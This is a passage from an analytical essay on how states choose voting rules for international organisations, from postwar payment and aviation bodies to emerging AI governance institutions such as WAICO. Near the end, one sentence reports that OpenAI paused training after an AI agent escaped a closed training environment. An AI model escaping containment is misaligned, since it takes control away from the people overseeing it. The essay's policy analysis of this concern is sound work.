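After the Second World War, European countries traded under some two hundred bilateral agreements, each meant to balance trade between two countries. Gold and dollars were scarce, so a government that had used up its credit with a trading partner would restrict or stop imports from that country. France stopped buying from Belgium altogether in late 1947.

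Governments could have freed some of this credit by cancelling debts against one another. *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe* (Oatley, 2001) gives an example in which Britain owes $6 million to Italy and $5 million to Belgium, while Italy owes $6 million to Belgium. If Italy pays Belgium with its claim on Britain, a single British debt of $11 million to Belgium replaces three debts totalling $17 million.

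The first scheme of this kind kept national vetoes. Debts could cancel out automatically only if this left no country owing more to another, and any other cancellation needed the consent of every government involved. Eight of the thirteen participants reserved the right to refuse even automatic cancellations. In 1948, full clearing could have cancelled $278.9 million of debt, but the first round cancelled only $1.7 million.

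A working scheme needed both creditors and debtors. The creditors, led by Belgium, wanted payment in gold or dollars, while the debtors, led by Britain, wanted more credit. They also disagreed about which side should change its domestic economic policy. Debtors were spending heavily to keep employment high, and creditors were holding spending down to keep prices stable.

The United States was just as necessary, because only American dollars could satisfy both sides. It held back until 1950, fearing that the money would encourage European governments to import more than they could afford and to put off competing with American goods.

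V2 predicts that the United States, as the main contributor, would get the most control. V3 predicts that European governments would want vetoes, because none knew how much hard currency it would gain or lose.

The European Payments Union, created in 1950, partly fits both predictions. The United States wanted a managing board that could decide on governments' economic policies by majority vote. Creditors and debtors preferred unanimity, because neither knew which would control the majority. The board did get majority voting, but its decisions had to go through committees of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, the body that coordinated American aid, where every government had a veto. The founding agreement also gave the board no right to initiate proposals about economic policy.

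The union was a success. By 1954, governments had freed 80% of trade within Europe from quotas, and they renewed the arrangement every two years until the late 1950s. American money probably contributed more to this success than the voting rule did. Each member had a quota in the union, divided into five equal slices. Suppose a debtor and a creditor each had a quota of $500 million. A debtor that owed $300 million paid no gold on the first slice, 20% on the second and 40% on the third, or $60 million in all. A creditor with claims of $300 million received no gold on the first slice and 50% on each of the next two, or $100 million in all. The American contribution covered the $40 million difference, so each side got better terms than the other could have offered.

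The United States gained no more influence over the union's operations than the European governments had. Oatley calls this inconsistent with V2 and attributes it to the United States not being a member of the parent organisation. Koremenos and colleagues, who organised the project, counted the case as qualified support for V2, partly because the United States also had influence through the conditions on its aid. But if any kind of influence counts as control, almost any large contributor will seem to confirm V2.

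The evidence for V3 is more direct, because the records show governments asking for a veto when they could not tell who would win the votes. But the governments knew exactly what was in dispute. The case would be at least as good evidence for the conjecture linking vetoes to distribution problems, which the organisers dropped.

### Unanimous air fares

After the war, international airlines needed to know which of them could fly where, how many seats they could offer, and what they could charge. American airlines were more efficient than British ones, so the United States wanted competition and Britain wanted regulation. A conference in Chicago in 1944 failed to settle these questions for all countries together.

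Britain and the United States reached their own compromise in Bermuda in 1946. According to *The Legal Impacts of COVID-19 in the Travel, Tourism and Hospitality Industry*, the United States agreed to let the airlines' association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), set fares, and in return Britain let the airlines decide how many seats to offer. The agreement also listed the cities that airlines could serve, as the Cato Institute notes, and became the model for thousands of others. According to IATA's history of the period, governments insisted on overseeing fares but could not in practice work them out themselves, so they left this to the airlines and kept the right of final approval.

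Nobody could run an international route without the consent of the country at the other end. A small state with a useful airport was therefore hard to do without, even if it supplied few passengers. V1 predicts that such a large group would give up individual vetoes, while V3 predicts that it would keep them, because the market was new and its growth hard to foresee.

The airlines chose unanimity. At their first worldwide conference, in Rio de Janeiro in 1947, they agreed on almost 400 resolutions without a dissenting vote. Every airline had to approve the fares on major routes, which determined the fares on smaller ones. Richards (2001), in *Institutions for Flying*, points out that governments had to approve the results and owned most of the airlines, so in effect each state had a veto as well.

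This case counted against V1. Koremenos and colleagues explain it by the importance governments attached to sovereignty over air transport, for both prestige and security. That is plausible, but a researcher cannot tell from V1 when sovereignty will matter more than the number of members. Buchanan and Tullock's argument about severe harm fits better. The number of members is also less clear than it seems, because pairs of governments negotiated routes and capacity. Only fares required everyone's agreement, so vetoes could not bring the whole system to a halt.

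The arrangement lasted for more than thirty years, and competition from outside the association helped end it. In the late 1960s several Asian airlines, including Singapore Airlines and Cathay Pacific, chose not to join. A few years later, Time reported that a dozen airlines had begun advertising transatlantic youth fares of $199 to $220, as much as $253 below the regular peak price. Pan Am, TWA, Air Canada and Britain's BOAC were reportedly ready to leave if the other members refused wider cuts. One of their negotiators complained about "little airlines like Air Afrique telling us what we can charge".

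The members were also considering a new rule that would let 70% of the airlines flying a route approve its fares. Most members opposed it, but Time wrote that the threat to leave might change their minds. The rule would have taken the veto away from airlines with no stake in a route, but left those that flew it some protection as a group.

Unanimity had not made the airlines comply either, contrary to what we would expect from Maggi and Morelli's model. A veto protects a member from rules it dislikes, but it does not stop that member from breaking rules it voted for. An airline could vote for a high fare, want all its rivals to charge it, and still gain by selling its own seats for less. IATA employed inspectors and imposed fines, but *Institutions for Flying* reports that they completely failed to slow the cheating once it became very profitable in the early 1970s.

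The American government then challenged IATA's exemption from competition law. After hearings in 1979, IATA separated fare-setting from its other work. It retired the last of its standard reference fares in 2017. Governments gave up their own controls more slowly. Karagiannis and Heritier (2014), in *Politics and the manufacturing of a transatlantic market for civil aviation (1944-2010)*, describe transatlantic aviation as one of the industrial world's most tightly regulated markets until the mid-1990s.

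Richards, who wrote the rational design study, had explained the same institutions differently two years earlier. *Toward a Positive Theory of International Institutions* (Richards 1999) argued that researchers had neglected domestic politics, which shapes governments' reasons for creating and keeping institutions. The two accounts are compatible, since domestic politics could explain what governments wanted and rational design could explain how they tried to get it. But if domestic politics can also explain the institutions, the case is weaker evidence for the conjectures than its scores suggest.

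### Weighted votes for satellites

In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could launch a communications satellite. According to Forethought's research note, the US could have built a worldwide system alone, but it wanted the public relations benefits of an international organisation and was willing to give up some control to get them. It also had a practical reason to cooperate, because a telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end and foreign governments controlled the stations abroad.

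For the organisation later called Intelsat, V2 clearly predicts weighted votes with a very large American share. The 1964 interim agreement that created it gave 61% of the votes to Comsat, the company that represented the United States. Western European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%.

Comsat held a majority of the votes, but important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. If 60 days passed without a decision, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without Europe. The European members together could therefore delay an important decision but not prevent it, while the United States could block one. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement did not allow Comsat's to fall below 50.6%.

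The agreement was temporary, and its members had to negotiate a permanent one, which they signed in 1971. It based each member's votes on its use of the satellites, up to a limit of 40% of the total. Substantive decisions needed either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their votes. The United States could no longer decide with a few small partners. It also could not block a decision alone, because it needed three other governors to stop a proposal from passing by the second route. As other countries used the system more, the US share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

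V2 explains both stages quite well. The United States had most of the votes when it supplied most of the money and all the launches, and fewer when others supplied more of the business. The time limit also helped, because European governments could accept weak voting power in 1964 if they expected another chance to negotiate before the arrangement became permanent.

Intelsat carried much of the world's intercontinental telephone and television traffic for decades. Undersea cables and private satellites later gave its customers alternatives, and its members privatised it in 2001. The voting rules did not prevent the system from working. However, its members were selling a service in high demand, so they had fewer reasons to obstruct one another than rivals dividing a fixed sum.

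### Seabed mining and the missing contributor

The deep ocean floor holds lumps of metal ore that belong to no country. In the 1970s governments expected companies to begin collecting them soon and wanted to settle in advance who could mine and who would share the proceeds. A UN conference set these rules in the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the International Seabed Authority.

Only a few rich countries had companies with the necessary money and technology. Developing countries had most of the votes at the conference, and many had been campaigning against weighted voting since the 1960s, as Forethought recounts. All three conjectures apply. Individual vetoes were impractical with well over a hundred prospective members. The main investors could demand extra control, and everyone had a reason to want some power to block decisions because the industry did not exist yet and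 its future was uncertain.

The 1982 text gave each state one vote in the full Assembly and in a Council of 36 members. The Council reserved seats for the largest consumers, investors and exporters, but their votes counted the same as any other member's. Decisions required a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. With all 36 members voting, blocking a decision took thirteen states under the two-thirds rule and ten under the three-quarters rule. The investors could not be sure of finding that many.

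President Reagan had said that the United States wanted its role in decisions to reflect its economic interests and financial contribution, and that no amendment should bind it without its consent. Under the 1982 text, three-quarters of the members could eventually change the mining system for everyone. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with the United States against. The United States also objected to limits on production and the compulsory transfer of mining technology.

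The majority won the vote but could not make the outvoted states join. The United States and several other industrial countries passed laws to license their own companies to mine the seabed. By 1993, sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force, but almost all were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the states that could pay for it or do any mining.

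Governments therefore revised the arrangement in 1994. The Council still tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, most substantive decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority of any one *chamber* can block them. The four chambers are the four large consumers, the four main investors, the four exporters, and the developing countries on the Council. Three large consumers or three investors can now stop a decision that once took ten or thirteen states to block. The agreement also reserved a seat for the country with the largest economy at the time, which was the United States.

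Germany, Japan, Britain, France and China all joined after the revision, but the United States did not. Forethought tentatively attributes this to the refusal of weighted votes, but that does not fit the sequence of events. The revision satisfied the Clinton administration, which signed the agreement in 1994 and sent it to the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. In 2012, 34 senators declared that they would vote against it, just enough to defeat it.

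The United States still benefits from being able to act outside the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Authority had not adopted rules for commercial mining by its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. The Council has to adopt those rules by consensus, which makes delay easier, though low metal prices and fears for the ocean environment also reduced the pressure to finish.

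As evidence for V2, the case shows fairly clearly that an organisation can lose its most important contributors by giving them too little control, but it does not show that giving them more control will bring them in.

### What happens behind a consensus

States do not always use voting rules as written. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT's text allowed majority votes, but from 1959 its members took nearly all decisions by consensus. In principle, this gave the smallest member as much power to block a decision as the United States had. Steinberg argues that the United States and the European Community still got most of what they wanted, because they could threaten to take their trade elsewhere.

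The best example is the creation of the WTO. In the 1980s many developing countries opposed binding world rules on patents and services, and they could have blocked an attempt to add such rules to GATT. The Americans and Europeans instead put everything into a single package, accepted all of it when they joined the new organisation, and withdrew from the old agreement. The consensus rule stayed in place, but any country that refused the package would have lost the access to American and European markets that GATT had guaranteed, a loss far too great to make objecting worthwhile.

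Powerful states could demand weighted votes, but Steinberg argues that they keep consensus because it provides information and legitimacy. A weaker state that can object has a reason to reveal which terms it could not accept, which helps stronger states write a text that will survive. Governments can also defend a decision more easily at home if they formally consented to it.

The threat of exit works best when the leading states agree with each other and the others have nowhere else to sell. It does not always prevent objections. In March 2026, for example, Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension of the ban on digital customs duties. Steinberg's account explains why small states often withhold objections under consensus, but not why every state would.

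Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations have two sets of rules. Formal rules govern ordinary business and give other members a real say, while informal rules let the leading state take control when its vital interests are at stake. The leading state could insist on a larger share of the formal votes, but other states would then have less reason to take part. They tolerate its occasional interventions because they value the organisation and their own votes usually count.

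IMF managers and staff prepare the loans, and the Executive Board rarely rejects one. The United States can therefore get its way by dealing with the managers before any proposal reaches the Board. In early 1995 it pressed the Fund to rescue Mexico, and the Fund approved a loan of nearly $18 billion within days. Several European directors abstained but did not block the loan.

If Stone is right, vote shares are a poor measure of the most powerful member's control. The American share of IMF votes has fallen by about half since the 1940s, but American influence in a crisis may not have fallen with it. Tests of V2 that count only votes would then understate how unequal control is. Behind-the-scenes pressure is hard to detect because, when it succeeds, it looks much like agreement. Stone looks for evidence of it in the terms of IMF loans and finds that borrowers important to the United States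 tended to get easier terms.

### Bargain or imposition?

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber challenges the assumption that states create organisations to advance their joint interests. Gruber argues that some states join an organisation they would have preferred never to exist, because other states can create it without them and staying out would be worse than joining. Gruber calls the other states' ability to proceed without them *go-it-alone power*.

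Suppose states A, B and C each gain 4 a year from existing trade. If A and B form a bloc without C, they get 6 each, and C falls to 2 because it loses customers. If C joins on their terms, A and B get 7 each and C gets 3. C joins voluntarily because 3 is better than 2, but it is worse off than when it had 4. This result depends on what A and B could get without C. If a bloc without C would give them only 3 each, their threat to go ahead would not be credible, and C could refuse any terms that left it with less than 4.

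One of Gruber's main examples is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After Canada and the United States agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexico risked losing sales and investment to Canada. In Gruber's view, the Mexican government would have preferred the situation before that agreement, but the other two had removed that option. By the same reasoning, a state might accept a voting rule that leaves it almost powerless, and its signature would not show that the rule served its interests.

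Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, makes the related criticism that when states disagree about an organisation's design, power helps to decide whose preference prevails. Roger tested this on a different design choice, whether states create an organisation by treaty or by a non-binding agreement, as they did with the G20. The number of organisations created by non-binding agreement grew from 31 in 1975 to 179 in 2005. The type of cooperation problem explained part of the choice, but domestic constraints and the independence of officials in powerful states also mattered. Roger notes that regional bodies with the same task, such as fighting money laundering, often differ in how formal they are, which the task cannot explain.

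Koremenos and colleagues answer that power and rational design are compatible, and that researchers could add power to the framework as another cause. They also point out that power depends on the issue. A strong state may therefore have to bargain where its strength is of no use. The United States was vastly stronger than North Korea, but North Korea traded so little that it had little to fear from sanctions, so the United States offered it nuclear reactors in return for limits on its weapons programme.

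This reasonably answers the charge that the theory ignores power altogether. It answers Gruber less well, because he claims that some members lose from an organisation's existence. Koremenos and colleagues nearly concede his point when they say that power may show up in who gets what, and that studying only the institutions states created may bias their results.

The rational design account predicts that the leading state will make concessions on voting when it needs the other states, while Gruber expects it to offer few when it can go ahead without them. The cases can be compared on whether the leading state needed the others and how much it conceded.

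| Case | What the leading states could do alone | What happened | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Payments Union | Withhold dollars, but not clear Europe's debts | European governments kept a veto and the United States had no vote | Bargain |
| Air fares, 1940s | Close their own airports, but not open others | The United States accepted unanimity | Bargain |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Launch satellites, but not run foreign ground stations | The United States took 61% of the votes and accepted a time limit | Either |
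| Seabed Authority, 1982–94 | License their own mining companies | Industrial states stayed out until the others revised the rules | Either |
| Creation of the WTO | Replace the old agreement and withdraw market access | Developing countries accepted rules they had opposed | Imposition |

The accounts are easiest to tell apart in the cases of the payments union and the WTO. European governments resisted for more than two years and got a veto in the payments union, even though the United States was paying. In the WTO case, the leading states had a credible way to proceed without the opponents. Intelsat is ambiguous because a large contributor would expect a large share of the votes under V2, but a state able to go ahead alone could also have imposed that share. The Seabed Authority does not fit the usual pattern of imposition, since the weaker states wrote the first rules and the stronger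 ones refused them. But the revision of those rules shows that being able to stay out can matter more than having a vote.

Even the WTO case does not settle whether Gruber is right, because developing countries also gained better market access for their textiles and a stronger system for settling disputes, so some may have been better off overall. To confirm his account, a researcher would need to know how each government ranked keeping the old arrangement, joining the new one, and staying outside the new one. Governments rarely record their views of all three, and those that lost a negotiation have reason to exaggerate their losses.

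Four negotiations chosen because they are interesting also cannot show how often either account is right. Uncertainty was high in all of them, so they don't provide the comparison with a less uncertain case that V3 would need. They can show that it is possible for a large group to keep unanimity, as one did on air fares, and for a main contributor to pay without getting a vote, as one did in the payments union.

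In all four cases, the United States was either the largest contributor or the most important absentee, and it faced no rival of similar weight in the negotiations. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the payments union nor Intelsat, and its companies were not the ones that the seabed Authority needed most. The cases are therefore much more useful for predicting how one dominant state would bargain with many smaller ones than for predicting how two hostile powers, each able to wreck the organisation by staying out, would agree on a voting rule.

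## The rules chosen and proposed for AI bodies so far

China has founded an intergovernmental organisation for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

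Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 members, most of them in Asia and Africa. The United States, India, Japan, Britain and the EU countries are not members.

China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by then and that China was the first to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO still needed two more before its members could vote.

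### Equal votes in Shanghai

WAICO has a Council, in which every member sits, and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, gives the fullest account of the rules. Under Article 7 of the agreement, two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to take a decision. The Council first seeks consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

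How many votes this takes depends on how many members turn up. The table assumes that nobody abstains.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Opponents who can block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of 20. He also warns that an organisation with only three members could take a decision with one vote in favour, but that could happen only if everyone else present abstained. If two members voted, each would in effect have a veto.

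China has one vote, like Lesotho, and in a full meeting of 38 members it would need twelve allies to block a proposal. The consensus stage might protect it better, depending on who decides that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. If the chair decides, a chair sympathetic to China could delay a vote for a long time. The Council elects its chair with regard to geographical balance, but the agreement does not define the chair's powers. The members will probably settle those in their rules of procedure.

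Members' contributions are less equal than their votes. The Council sets each member's annual payment on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider how developed a member is and what it can afford. The organisation may earn money from its projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves them and they do not distort its purposes. Unless the financial rules add protection, members that pay little could outvote the largest contributors on the budget.

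A dissatisfied member can leave WAICO with at least a year's notice but must still pay any contributions it owes. WAICO therefore resembles the many organisations in which Daßler and colleagues found both majority voting and an exit clause.

Magliveras mentions no rule for amending the agreement. A two-thirds rule for ordinary business gives much less protection if two-thirds of the members can also change the treaty. The United States objected to a similar power in the 1982 seabed convention. Barberà and Jackson's results suggest that a state will accept being outvoted more readily if it can veto changes to the voting rule itself.

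### Why China settled for one vote

China's AI industry is far larger than that of most other members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China's core AI businesses were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, while SESEC describes most members' technological capabilities as limited. One might therefore have expected China to ask for more votes, as the United States did in Intelsat.

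Equal votes suit the purpose China has given the organisation. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the "Global South", meaning mostly poorer countries outside the West. At the same event, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said every nation needs a seat at the table. Weighted voting, which many developing countries have campaigned against for decades, would have made it hard to present the organisation this way. A rational design theorist could say that China offered equal votes because it needed these states to join. Wendt could say that China followed the norm that sovereign states are equals. Both explanations predict equal votes, so we cannot tell from the rule which is right.

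China may not need extra votes, because it hosts WAICO's headquarters and would probably supply much of the technology and training that other members want. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be truly pluralist or will in practice spread Chinese-led standards. If it does the latter, it will resemble Stone's account of the IMF, in which the leading state gets its way before anyone votes. This comparison can't be tested yet, because Stone drew on decades of loan records and WAICO has not made any decisions.

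The organisation also has little to impose on its members. Its functions are to match the supply of AI technology with demand, help members build their capabilities, encourage open-source software, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of views from the Central European institute CEIAS, one researcher suggests that it may be a mistake to think of WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body. If its main work turns out to be training and technology deals, members will care more about what China offers them than about how the Council votes.

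### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly has chosen a different kind of body, a panel of 40 experts who assess the effects and risks of AI. The Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, along with a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took the consensus as a sign of broad support.

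The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution that day, but it let the resolution pass without one. It was evidently willing to vote alone, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

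The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2 over strong American objections (AP, 2026). The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and argued that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed. Guterres said the panel would help all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity.

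The United States lost because the General Assembly gives nobody a veto. That rule dates from 1945, so no government chose it with AI in mind. It applied to the panel because governments gave the job to an existing organisation. This is what Duffield meant when he complained that rational design theory neglects existing institutions. The panel's founders did choose the forum, and those who wanted to stop the United States from blocking the panel had a good reason to prefer the Assembly to the Security Council. It is hard to know whether they reasoned this way.

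The United States objected to the UN's role, and a different voting rule would probably not have removed that objection. A veto would have let the United States stop the panel, which is more than the protection against harmful decisions that V3 describes. When a state would rather have no organisation, more control may only help it prevent the organisation from working.

### The Council of Europe's convention

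The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it. It sets general obligations, such as protecting privacy and providing remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and leaves each state to carry them out through its own laws.

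The treaty adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) creates a Conference of the Parties, in which the states that have joined discuss how the treaty is working. The conference adopts its rules of procedure by consensus. It can propose amendments, but the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's own members, has to approve them. An amendment then takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Non-European parties have no vote in the committee, but any of them can block an amendment by not accepting it.

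Similarly, a state from outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the negotiations can join only if all the existing parties consent. China is in this position, so a single party could keep it out.

The treaty also contains several substitutes for a veto. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can apply its principles directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies by other means. A party can leave with about three months' notice. These provisions let governments with different approaches to regulation sign the same text, but they also reduce what it requires.

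Governments that could not foresee how AI would develop gave every party a veto over changes. This fits V3, but the vetoes may reflect the Council of Europe's habits more than uncertainty over AI. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime has nearly the same rules for amendments and new members, so the negotiators seem to have used the organisation's standard clauses.

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). By August 2026, Magliveras noted, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. Vetoes over future amendments had evidently not been enough to persuade governments to join quickly.

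### American and British positions in late 2026

The American government's opposition goes well beyond the UN panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). However, he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

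The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

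By choosing the G20, Britain has largely chosen consensus as the decision rule, because the G20 has no founding treaty and no voting procedure. The United States and China are both members, so in principle either could prevent a joint statement. In practice, this depends on the country in the chair. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, South Africa and the other members adopted a declaration that the United States, which had stayed away, did not want. A British government could try to adopt the Manchester Compact without the United States in the same way, but a compact on controlling advanced AI would achieve little without American participation, because American companies build much of that AI.

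Britain is seeking shared principles and the United States opposes strong international control under any voting rule, so the two governments do not yet disagree about voting rules. A dispute over them would become likely only if both accepted that a common body should make some decisions.

### Proposals for stronger bodies

*Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang on Völkerrechtsblog, describes a much more powerful WAICO than the one states had signed an agreement to create eight days earlier. Huang's version would set binding standards for high-risk AI, check whether members obeyed them, and help settle disputes. Huang wants "sovereign equality" in the bodies where all members meet, to give poorer countries leverage and keep technologically advanced ones from dominating. Huang does not specify a voting threshold or say whether any state would have a veto.

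Because states might not agree on much at first, Huang proposes that the organisation begin with a general convention and add obligations through later protocols as consensus allows. Separate bodies for sharing computing power and for evaluating advanced AI models would each have a protocol with its own voting rules. Separate rules could help because a state might accept majority rule for allocating computer time but insist on a veto over safety standards, though negotiators would still have to agree on both rules.

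A more serious problem with the proposal is that states receiving technology could outvote those supplying it if all members had equal votes and no veto. Advanced countries would finance a fund for transferring technology, and licences for some high-risk systems would require technology sharing. The 1982 seabed convention combined equal votes with compulsory transfers of mining technology, and the United States and several other industrial countries refused to join. Huang explains why poorer states would want equal votes, but gives richer states little reason to accept them.

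Some organisations that share expensive research facilities give larger contributors more votes, and others do not. In the fusion project ITER, the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, according to Forethought. This fits V2 well, because the EU hosts the reactor and pays close to half of the construction costs. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also collects much more from its richer members, but gives each member state one vote. Some people propose international AI laboratories modelled on CERN. Its one-vote rule may be hard to transfer to a project with American and Chinese members, because CERN's founders were neighbouring European countries, none of which dominated the field.

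In May 2026 OpenAI proposed an international body that the United States would lead and China would join. Leadership could mean anything from providing the chair to holding the only veto. Suppose the United States had 40% of the votes, China 30% and all other members 30%, and decisions needed 70%. The United States could block any decision alone, but it could join with the other members to outvote China. Raising either the threshold or China's share of the votes by one percentage point would give China a veto too.

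Other proposals would put more pressure on states to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an organisation that would certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting AI chips to them. States that stayed out could lose trade and access to chips, so they might join with less control over the organisation than they would otherwise demand. Gruber would call this go-it-alone power. It would work well against a small state that needs foreign markets and chips, but much less well against a country that can make its own chips.

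Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, tracks the chips it requires and restricts dangerous research. Both countries would have to cooperate, because either could defeat the limits by training large models itself. The logic of the Shapley value therefore implies that the two should have about equal control, and each much more than any other member, even if one had more chips.

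### What the agreed rules reveal

The table scores the three sets of rules that states have agreed on against the conjectures about size (V1), contributions (V2) and uncertainty (V3).

| Rule | V1: less individual control with more members | V2: more control for larger contributors | V3: more power to block under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO Council: consensus, then two-thirds | Fits | Does not fit | Fits in part |
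| UN vote on the panel: majority | Fits, but inherited | Does not fit, but inherited | Does not fit, but inherited |
| Council of Europe convention: every party accepts amendments | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits, but probably copied |

WAICO's result on V1 fits Blake and Payton's data, which suggested that an organisation with about thirty founders would probably use some form of majority rule. On V3, the two-thirds threshold and the search for consensus give groups of states more power to block than a simple majority would, but no member has a veto, even though the future of AI is very uncertain. The result on V2 is clearer, since members have equal votes although they will pay different amounts and bring very different capabilities.

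None of this is strong evidence for or against the theory, because the votes have so little effect. In the earlier example with 27 states, vetoes were worthwhile only if harmful decisions did severe damage. If an organisation can only make recommendations, a state that loses a vote can ignore the result, so the harm is close to zero. Majority rule then yields about 0.9 per proposal and unanimity only 0.06. Greater uncertainty about AI barely changes this, as long as the organisation's decisions cannot do a member much damage. Recommendations also avoid the problem of compliance, because they do not bind members.

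For the same reason, China's acceptance of one vote in WAICO is weak evidence that it would accept the same in an organisation that could limit its AI companies. Large states also have equal votes in the General Assembly, but those with a Security Council veto have never offered to give it up.

Even a weak body can provide some evidence about why states want vetoes. If states insisted on vetoes where losing a vote would do them almost no harm, this would suggest that they value vetoes for reasons the theory leaves out, such as prestige. WAICO's members did not insist on them. The Council does make some decisions with real consequences, such as setting contributions, approving new members and deciding whose gifts to accept. Other organisations often use stricter rules for money and membership, but Magliveras describes no higher threshold for these matters in WAICO. This suggests that the founders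 either trusted one another or expected the sums to be small.

Magliveras thinks that WAICO might later produce legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. A member that had accepted a two-thirds vote for training programmes and technical cooperation could then be outvoted on how to regulate its own companies. It would have to obey, refuse, or leave after giving a year's notice.

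## Which voting rules states would accept for an AI agency

The AI bodies that states have created so far can do little to a member that loses a vote. In an agency with the power to limit how capable AI systems become, an outvoted state could lose an industry or a military advantage. Suppose governments negotiated such an agency, with about forty members including the United States and China. The American government currently rejects the idea, so forecasting the voting rules requires assuming that it has come to accept an agency.

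### How AI scores on the theory's variables

The companies with the strongest models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. A limit that either country ignored would achieve little, so power asymmetry is very high. Chip production depends on more countries. American companies design the most advanced chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines that only a Dutch company sells. By the logic of the Shapley value, Taiwan and the Netherlands could also ask for something in return for taking part, although neither has a leading AI developer.

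Limits would create a serious enforcement problem. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's leaders as writing that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Governments face the same Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a growing national stake in the most capable systems, because they are vital to security. Koremenos and colleagues point out that when a first strike could paralyse an opponent, enforcing an arms agreement matters far more than how many weapons each side may keep. Governments that thought a few months' lead in AI could be decisive would be in much the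 same position.

They would still have to agree on where to set the limit. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some agreed measure and the best Chinese one scores 90. A cap at 100 would stop American companies at once and let Chinese ones catch up, while slowing both at the same rate would preserve the American lead. Both governments might prefer either arrangement to an unlimited race, which makes this a distribution problem. According to Koremenos and colleagues, including more states can sometimes ease such problems, because negotiators have more ways to balance burdens and benefits and each state worries less about a rival's gains. Adding states would probably not help much here, because each of the two leading states worries most about the other's gains.

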